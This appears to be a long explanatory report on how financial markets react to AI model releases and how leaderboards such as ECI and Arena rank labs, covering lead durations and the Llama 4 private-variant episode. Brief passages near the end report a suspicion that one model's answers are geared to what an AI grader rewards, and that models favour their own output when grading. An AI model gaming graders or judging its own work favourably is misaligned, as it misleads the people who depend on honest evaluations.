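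Prices respond only to the unexpected part of the news, because they already reflect what investors expected. For example, a lab's shares might be worth $110 if its next model is strong and $90 if it is weak. If investors put the chance of a strong model at 80%, they will pay 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = $106 before the launch. A strong model then raises the price by less than 4%, while a weak one cuts it by 15%. Even a superb model may not move the price if everybody expected it.

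OpenAI and Anthropic have no listed shares, so researchers look for the effects of releases in bond prices or in the share prices of companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

### Alphabet after the Bard demonstration

The fall in Alphabet's share price in February 2023 is an early and famous market reaction to an AI product. Two days after Google announced Bard, Reuters pointed out a wrong answer in the promotional video. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with taking the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell 8%, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Reuters (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 3% the same day before giving up some of the gain.

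People often describe the drop in Alphabet's shares after Bard's wrong answer in an ad as a $100 billion mistake, which probably overstates the error's effect. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also blame a company event that failed to impress investors. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before. We can't separate the effects of these three causes using one day's price change, and with only one case, we can't average out other news.

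The size of the fall also suggests that investors were reacting to more than one wrong answer about a telescope. An 8% fall is what we would expect if investors had come to think Google was 16 percentage points more likely to lose half its value. The error alone wouldn't convince them of that, but Microsoft's challenge to Google's search business might, if they took the error as a sign that Google wasn't ready to respond.

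### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese model releases, 18 months apart, moved prices across the market much more. Taboga compares them, measuring each price change from the close on the first day of the window to the close on the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
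| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | — | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | — | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | — | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | — | −35.1% |

The futures are contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that track what traders think the two unlisted companies are worth. Few people trade them, so they are a less precise measure than share prices.

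The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek had charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It had also put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Investors reasoned that if labs could build strong models that cheaply, they would need far fewer chips.

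The largest market reaction to any AI model so far came a week after the model's release. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly on the 27th, after early figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. An event study with a window of a day or two around the release would have missed this reaction.

Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. Moonshot had not claimed a breakthrough in cost. Running the Artificial Analysis tests on K3 cost about $2,400, 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was much slower. Taboga therefore reads the July falls as news about competition, since buyers of near-frontier models now had one more seller. New competition is worst for companies that sell little else. Before K3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax sold a model in a neighbouring niche.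 Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have large businesses in other fields, and their shares barely moved.

Both windows were in an earnings season, when companies report their profits. In July, investors were also revaluing chipmakers generally, and the war between the US and Iran was escalating again. Taboga treats the figures as descriptions and does not try to isolate either model's effect. That caution is right for the indices, because the war alone could explain a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500, but it matters less when comparing similar companies. War and earnings season affected Alibaba and Tencent too, so Kimi K3 is the obvious explanation for Zhipu AI falling about 34 percentage points more than they did.

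A fall in a share price reflects what investors believe that day, and investors in January 2025 seem to have been wrong about chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

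### Which companies gain from a release

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) sort companies before each release, so they can't pick out the most interesting ones afterwards, as someone studying a single episode could. They use OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens, from January 2024 to April 2026, to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use. For each American company, they check how closely its shares moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks. They compare the fifth of companies whose shares moved most closely with it to the fifth at the other end.

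Across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% on average from the day of the release to five trading days later. The gap was 0.34% in weeks without one of these releases, and 1.0% for 36 releases by other companies.

Part of the 1.7% gap comes from differences in size, profitability and recent performance between the exposed companies and the others, which affect returns regardless of AI. After Borri and colleagues adjust for these differences, the gap around the 29 releases shrinks to 0.9%, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The gap around the other 36 falls to 0.25%, which is indistinguishable from zero. So investors probably favour exposed companies when a leading lab releases a model, but the evidence is not strong.

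The result also depends on the window. If it ends one day after the release, the adjusted gap is about 0.5% and no longer significant. US markets were closed on 20 January 2025 for a public holiday, so R1's longer window runs from the 21st to the 28th and just includes the sell-off.

Technology companies also differ in their exposure. AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, has the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has negative exposure. The vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. Some of this variation must be noise, because 13 weekly returns are very few for estimating one company's exposure. Averages over hundreds of companies are more reliable.

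### Why economists look at bonds

A share price depends on a company's future profits and on how much investors value money they will receive later. A US Treasury bond promises the same payments whatever happens in AI, so its price depends only on how much investors value that later money and on any doubt about whether the government will pay.

Investors usually quote a bond's yield, the annual interest rate a buyer earns by holding the bond to the end. For a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in *h* years and costs *P* today, the yield is *P*^(−1/*h*) − 1. Yields fall when people are willing to pay more for future money. A ten-year bond of this kind costs 64.4 cents at a yield of 4.5% and 65.0 cents at a yield of 4.4%. Traders call that a fall of 10 basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

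Expectations about AI could move bond yields in either direction. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone have none, so both groups buy fewer bonds and yields rise. People who are unsure what will happen to their income save more to be safe, which pushes yields down. If investors take either extreme seriously, the release of an impressive model should generally push yields up.

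### Bond yields around 30 releases

Bond yields have fallen around major AI model releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of the paper, yields on long-term Treasuries fall by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stay lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, also fall.

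Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. A day might come five days after one release and ten days before another. Andrews and Farboodi estimate a separate effect for each day relative to a release and assume that the effects of overlapping releases add together. This works less well if some releases matter much more than others.

Two tests compare the result with chance. The first draws 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. The second keeps the release dates but shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lines up with the wrong yields. Unlike the first, the second test accounts for labs responding to one another's launches, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs later data.

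Andrews and Farboodi also separate good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which it has to seem human to a judge trying to expose it as a machine, have general robotic abilities, and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi compare the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 days after it. Forecasters moved the date earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

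The table gives p-values, adjusted for the fact that testing many bonds makes a lucky result more likely:

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Sliding yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Sliding yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
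| 13 with later forecasts | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Sliding yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fall mainly around the 17 releases that forecasters took as good news. The falls are much clearer in the shorter window, so the evidence that yields fall is stronger than the evidence that they stay lower for six weeks.

The groups are small, so a clear effect in one and none in the other could still be luck. A better test is to rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and check whether yields rank in the same order. For ten-year Treasuries, the rank correlation is 0.50 in the shorter window (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). In the longer window it drops to 0.15, which could easily be chance.

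Oddly, yields fall after good news but don't rise after bad news, perhaps because the bad news wasn't very bad. The Metaculus forecast probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to move after that, so these averages come mostly from the early releases.

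Share prices show much less of a reaction. Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly move as they do around random dates. This is compatible with the gap Borri and colleagues found, because an index can stay flat while some of its stocks rise and others fall.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest explanation is that releases make investors expect slower growth, or make them think an extreme outcome, either doom or limitless wealth, is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have to lower the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total.

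These totals are hard to believe. The American economy normally grows by two or three percent a year, and it would be strange if three years of rapid progress in AI had led investors to expect half that growth. Andrews and Farboodi themselves describe some of the assumptions behind the numbers as implausible.

A lower chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. After a catastrophe, an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS due in the same year would both be worthless, so a change in the chance of catastrophe should affect their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at longer maturities, which suggests that investors expected lower inflation, among other things.

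Another explanation is that AI changes who has the money. If a better model enriches shareholders but threatens the wages of people who own no shares, those workers may save more in safe bonds, even as the economy grows faster. The newly rich also tend to save a larger share of their wealth, partly in bonds. Either effect can lower yields without anybody expecting AI to disappoint.

A third possibility is that AI makes the government's debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from official budget estimates. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which benefits bondholders. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points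 if investors fully took it into account.

In the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. Kung and Paron estimate that only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth per release, or 0.2 points over all 17, could explain this fall by raising tax revenue and making government debt safer. That is far easier to believe than a collapse in growth expectations. But the price of insurance against an American default, which should fall if the debt becomes safer, shows no clear pattern around releases. Congress might also spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

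Investors may also expect AI to lead the US Federal Reserve to lower interest rates. Dolan suggests this in *Bonds swept up in leap of faith on AI productivity*, a February 2026 Reuters column written after bond yields fell to their lowest level of the year following a run of AI launches. If AI lets companies produce more with the same workers, prices rise more slowly and the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle, cited in the column, argues instead that building data centres costs trillions of dollars and that competition for that money should push rates up, as it did during the internet boom of the late 1990s.

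### Closed and open-weight releases

All of these explanations assume that yields respond to progress in AI. Björkegren gives a reason to doubt this in a January 2026 paper, which applies the same method to 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight ones. The additions include models from Meta, Alibaba and the French lab Mistral, as well as the open models that Google and OpenAI release alongside their closed ones.

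Fifteen trading days after a release, the yield on 30-year Treasuries is 13 to 18 basis points below its usual trend if the model is closed, and 11 to 15 basis points above it if the model is open-weight. When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, these effects cancel and the average is close to zero.

Open-weight models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many come from China, so the difference might not be due to their open weights. Björkegren checks this by splitting the releases by Arena score, by distance from the best model at the time, by whether Metaculus forecasts moved, and, among open models, by whether a Chinese lab made them. None of these splits produces a consistent difference.

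The fall after closed releases is better supported than the rise after open releases. The rise has p-values of 0.04 to 0.08 and is hard to distinguish from chance in some tests. It is also smaller in a window of five days either side of the release.

The result about Metaculus forecasts seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but the samples differ. If good news lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, a sample with equal numbers of each will show no overall effect. Björkegren's estimates lean toward this pattern but are too imprecise to settle the question. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fall after good news, though less significantly.

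The explanation for falling yields that best fits this pattern is who gets the money. Profits from a closed model go mainly to the lab, its investors and its suppliers, who are likely to save much of them. Anyone can build on an open model, and the companies that do may borrow to pay for it, which raises yields. Pessimism about growth fits poorly, because it is hard to see why investors would expect a closed model to slow the economy and a similar open one to speed it up. Björkegren leaves the question open and allows that the dates may coincide with unrelated market movements.

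### How far to trust the bond results

There are fewer independent events than releases because the windows around them overlap. Each of Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows covers 61 trading days, so the sixteen in 2025 total 976 days in a year with about 250 trading days, and an average day falls inside nearly four windows. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 all came out within ten days in February 2025, and no calculation can reliably identify which of them moved yields.

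DeepSeek R1 shows how this method can go wrong. On 27 January 2025, as technology shares fell sharply, investors moved into safe government debt and the ten-year yield fell 9 basis points to 4.544%, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. R1 is not on Andrews and Farboodi's main list, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini came out on 30 and 31 January, and the fall lies inside the windows of both. Their calculation therefore counts it as a response to two American models that had not yet been released. Dropping any one date from the list leaves their results much the same, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes them statistically insignificant.

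Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi think this may be due to leaks, since outside testers often have a model early. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But 10 to 15 trading days seems early for a leak to affect bond prices, given that bets on GPT-5's release date moved only four days ahead. People can start talking about a model's quality before its release date leaks, so leaks remain possible. Alternatively, yields may have been falling for some other reason that happened to precede releases.

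Researchers differ on what counts as the release date. Andrews and Farboodi date Bard from its announcement, six weeks before the public could use it. They date Gemini 2.0 from 30 January 2025, while Borri and colleagues use 11 December 2024, when Google presented the first model in the family. The December date falls outside even the longer window around the January one.

Labs choose their release dates too, so those dates are less random than the placebo dates. A lab might avoid the week of a Federal Reserve meeting or launch when technology shares are doing well. To check whether this matters, Andrews and Farboodi draw placebo dates from days with scheduled news, including Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and the big technology companies' conferences. The falls after good news remain significant for long-term bonds, both in this test and when the calculation accounts for economic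 surprises, stock-market volatility and the general tone of the news. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of dates doesn't explain the pattern.

The pattern also held when the sample grew from 17 releases in the earlier version to 30 in the current one. Yields fall after good news in each of the three periods that Andrews and Farboodi examine separately (late 2022 to 2023, 2024 and 2025).

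Both bond studies end in 2025, but 2026 has been different. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reports that ten-year yields rose over seven months to their highest level in more than two decades, partly because of inflation and partly because of borrowing to pay for AI. Companies with good credit ratings had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds during the year, 29% more than at the same point in 2025. Thomas had predicted this. Releases may still have lowered yields a little for a few weeks at a time, but the cost of building AI seems to have affected them far more.

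Ten-year yields then fell by about 17 basis points in one week this autumn, while the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5%. The Straits Times links this to signs of slower revenue growth at Anthropic and falling prices for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Yields fell that week on bad news about AI, not on good news as in Andrews and Farboodi's sample. Anyone who had bought long-term Treasuries because of the earlier pattern and held them through those seven months would have had a loss.

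## How a lead is measured and how long it lasts

Share prices reflect how investors judge a launch, but people who want to know which lab is ahead mostly look at two public rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on benchmarks (tests with scored answers), and the Arena score is based on users' votes. The rankings often disagree, and first place on either one can change when no lab has released anything.

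### How ECI puts many tests on one scale

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with today's models. GPT-4 would score close to zero on the hardest current tests, and today's models score close to 100% on the easier tests of 2023. Near either end of the scale, a large difference in ability barely changes the score.

Epoch AI gets around this by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is:

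expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 0.2, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when its capability is 5 points higher, 88% when it is 10 points higher, and 99.8% when it is 30 points higher. At 99.8%, the test no longer separates strong models from very strong ones.

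Epoch infers each test's difficulty from models that have taken more than one test. Suppose model X scores 27% on test A, model Y scores 50% on test A and 12% on the harder test B, and model Z scores 50% on test B. If both tests have the same steepness, Y is 5 points ahead of X and Z is 10 points ahead of Y, so Z is 15 points ahead of X even though they have no test in common.

The real calculation does this for every model at once, and by mid-2026 it used more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, and only the gaps between models are meaningful.

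Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress. This conversion is rough. Epoch estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months.

Flaws in the underlying tests also affect the index. Some scores come from the labs, which may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Labs can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

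A more basic objection is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on the statistician's assumptions. This is a good reason to distrust claims that progress has sped up by an exact percentage, but it matters less for deciding who is first, which requires only a ranking.

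### How Arena turns votes into ratings

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that Arena's users ask their own varied questions, but warns that labs can tune their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

A plain count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who have not all met. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is:

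P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A is 20 points ahead, 10^(−20/400) is 0.891, so the chance that a voter with a preference chooses A is 1/1.891, or 52.9%. Somebody who tried both models a few times would not notice the difference.

The last column of this table shows how many direct votes Arena would need to tell such a gap from a tie at the usual 95% level:

| Gap in rating | Chance that the leader wins a vote | Votes needed |
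|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 |

Arena chooses the ratings that make its collected votes most probable. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time. Real voters may not be this consistent. For example, C might be better than A at poetry, which a single rating per model cannot show.

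Arena also has to correct for voting habits unrelated to model quality. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that users in these chats favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its calculation for each bias, and warned that some scores would shift as it added older votes of this kind.

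### How long a lead lasts

Time at the top is how long a model or lab stays first on a given ranking. On ECI, GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI counted 17 models that had led since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

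The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reads this partly as a sign of much fiercer competition. But a lab often replaces its own leading model. Grouping Epoch's dated list of leaders by company gives longer spells:

| Lab in the lead | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
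| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 54 | Claude Fable 5 |

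Nine of the 17 changes of leading model after GPT-4 put a different lab in the lead. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. A lab's median completed spell in the lead was 78 days, or about 11 weeks. OpenAI led for 80% of the time between GPT-4 losing the lead and Fable 5's release, and three of its spells lasted about half a year. Competition became fiercer after GPT-4, but the seven-week figure overstates how often one company overtook another.

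Five of OpenAI's leading models were Pro versions, which use more computing power and cost more. Leaving them out reduces the number of changes in the leading model to 15 but keeps all nine changes in the leading lab. OpenAI's return to first place in December 2025 would then depend on the ordinary GPT-5.2 beating Gemini 3 Pro by a quarter of a point.

Every leader since 2023 has been an American model. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

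The number of lead changes has grown since Fable 5 took the lead. At 14 points a year, the best score should have risen by about 7 points between June and December, far more than Fable 5's margin. Fable 5.1 was on Arena by 2 September, GPT-6 Astra launched the next day, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If each of these four models took first place on ECI when it came out, the totals since February 2024 are now 21 changes of model and 12 of lab. These totals are a guess, because the last two models are about level in Epoch's results and a Gemini 4 model could have led for a while in between.

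#### Leads within the margin of error

Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352 days in first place by scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, although GPT-4's 90% confidence interval, the range in which its true score plausibly lies, ran from 120.8 to 130.1. Under a strict test that requires a new leader's whole interval to lie above GPT-4's, no model clearly beat GPT-4 until OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4's release. The measured length of GPT-4's lead therefore depends heavily on counting any increase as a change of leader.

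Epoch also recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have swapped places twice this way:

| When Epoch calculated the scores | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026, reported by ProPakistani (2026) | 160 | 161 |
| Early July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 |
| August 2026 or later | 161.71 | 162.48 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on 8 July, reports that seven newly added benchmarks had just started to count towards ECI. This may explain the July reversal, which did not require a change in either model. In the latest version, the intervals are 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the chance that Fable 5 is really the stronger model on this scale is only about 61%.

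### Private variants and the Llama 4 episode

Labs can test a model on Arena before announcing it. The model appears under a code name, because users might not vote fairly if they knew who made it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024 as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and Google's Nano Banana image model got its popular name from its code name on the site. The lab learns how the public will rate its model, and users get to try unreleased models for free.

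A lab can inflate its Arena score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested many. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised a lab's top score by about 100 points.

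Luck can explain only a small part of a 100-point gain. Suppose a lab submits ten identical models and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The random error in each rating is about 6 points, and the best of the ten will be rated about 10 points too high on average. With 27 models, the best will be rated about 13 points too high. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove that error. The rest of the gain has to come from real differences between the variants, so the main benefit of private testing is learning what Arena's voters like.

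That is roughly what happened with Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, based on a specially tuned variant. The version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena added it. ECI would have been a useful check, since Epoch gives the released model 133, below o1-mini from seven months earlier and more than 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader at the time.

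Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected from labs, and that Meta should have made clear the model was customised. Arena also updated its policies and published a sample of the votes so people could see what voters had preferred.

#### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also argue that closed labs benefited more from Arena than others did. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena showed some models from those two companies in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Labs can use the data to train their models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This result doesn't show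 whether the model got better at anything else.

Arena had also removed 205 of the 243 models from its comparisons, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removal affects ratings because a removed model's score is based only on past comparisons, not on comparisons with newer models.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that their model appeared less often than closed ones. They disclose this, and they submitted private variants themselves to measure the effect. Their interest in the result is a reason to check the estimates, but Arena did not dispute that private testing took place.

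Arena disputed how unfair it was, replying that any lab could submit models for testing, that some simply submitted more, and that the simulation wrongly treated a lab's variants as equally good. The calculation above supports Arena's position on luck, but it doesn't address the complaint that a lab with 27 attempts learns more about voters than a lab with one.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations:

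- publish every score, including those of private variants
- limit private variants, for example to three at a time per lab
- remove closed and open models at equal rates
- show models to users according to how uncertain their ratings are
- list every removed model

Arena rejected the first, arguing that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. It now announces retirements on GitHub, which partly addresses the last. Arena also dates new entries and changes of method in a public changelog, but it lists a model there only when the model joins a leaderboard. Variants that a lab tested and dropped do not appear, so outsiders still can't tell how many attempts went into a high score.

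### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Even honestly earned scores on both rankings may not predict how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on ECI.

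No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution when using one AI model to grade another.

Part of the 17-point gap may come from how benchmarks score answers. Most need answers that a computer or another model can score, so they leave out much of what an employer cares about, such as whether the model understood the request. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and suspects that its answers are geared to whatever an AI grader will reward. Altman has conceded that OpenAI has more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

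Epoch's comparison is also limited because it uses one organisation's tasks, and a law firm or a hospital might rank the models differently. It is still better evidence about office research than ECI, because people who do the job judged the finished work. In an earlier trial, an Epoch AI employee found that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine but needed rewriting from scratch, and estimated a 5% chance that a model would write a usable one by the end of 2026. That forecast seems reasonable given the November results.

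### Settings, test dates and missing models

Users can set how long most current models reason before answering, and the setting can decide which model ranks first. Fable 5.2, for example, leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, but only at its maximum setting. Leaderboards may also compare models at different settings. According to its changelog, Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its search leaderboard at the maximum setting on 13 October and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium. ECI gives each model one score regardless of setting, which avoids this problem but doesn't show that the best results may be expensive.

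Labs also choose the settings for their own launch charts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI ran Astra one level below its maximum effort and Fable at full effort, which favors Fable on quality but makes it look very expensive.

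The scores also covered different tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would raise its score to only 63%. Full marks there would close the whole gap only if Fable's average were below about 25%.

Which model leads can depend on the choice of tests, even if no one manipulates the results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 61.2% on FrontierSWE, which tests programming, but trails by 2.5 points on AutomationBench. In a weighted average of the two, Carbon comes first only if AutomationBench counts for more than 78% of the total. Fable therefore leads under most weightings of these two tests, but a company that cares only about automating business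 workflows should still prefer Carbon.

Some models enter a ranking weeks after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard on 31 July. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and was on the leaderboard three days later, so for four days only the newer model had a rank. Arena sometimes ranks a model before its general release, as it did with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, almost two weeks early.

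A score can also mix votes from different periods. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but Anthropic had taken the model offline and restored it, so Arena may have wanted to rate only the restored version. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a website that charts each lab's best rating over time, treats falling ratings as a sign that labs quietly weaken models after launch. That can happen, but changes in Arena's method or in users' questions can also lower a rating. The site notes that Arena tests models through the developer interface, so its ratings may not match what people get in a consumer app.

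Limited access further complicates the ranking. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1%, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro held first place on ECI for 47 days while Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch's published list of leaders leaves out. Anthropic also runs a private version of ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. The private scores aren't comparable with Epoch's, but they would let Anthropic estimate where an internal model stands before any outsider can.

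## Who has led in text, code, images, video and speech

ECI gives each model one score, which hides how uneven the labs are. Arena ranks chat, coding, images and video separately, and in late November 2025 Google was probably first in all four. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, lists Gemini 3 Pro as the leader in text, web development and vision (understanding images). Google's Nano Banana Pro led in images and its Veo 3.1 led in video. Google's lead in all four may have lasted only days, because Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 November, and by early January Anthropic was first in coding again.

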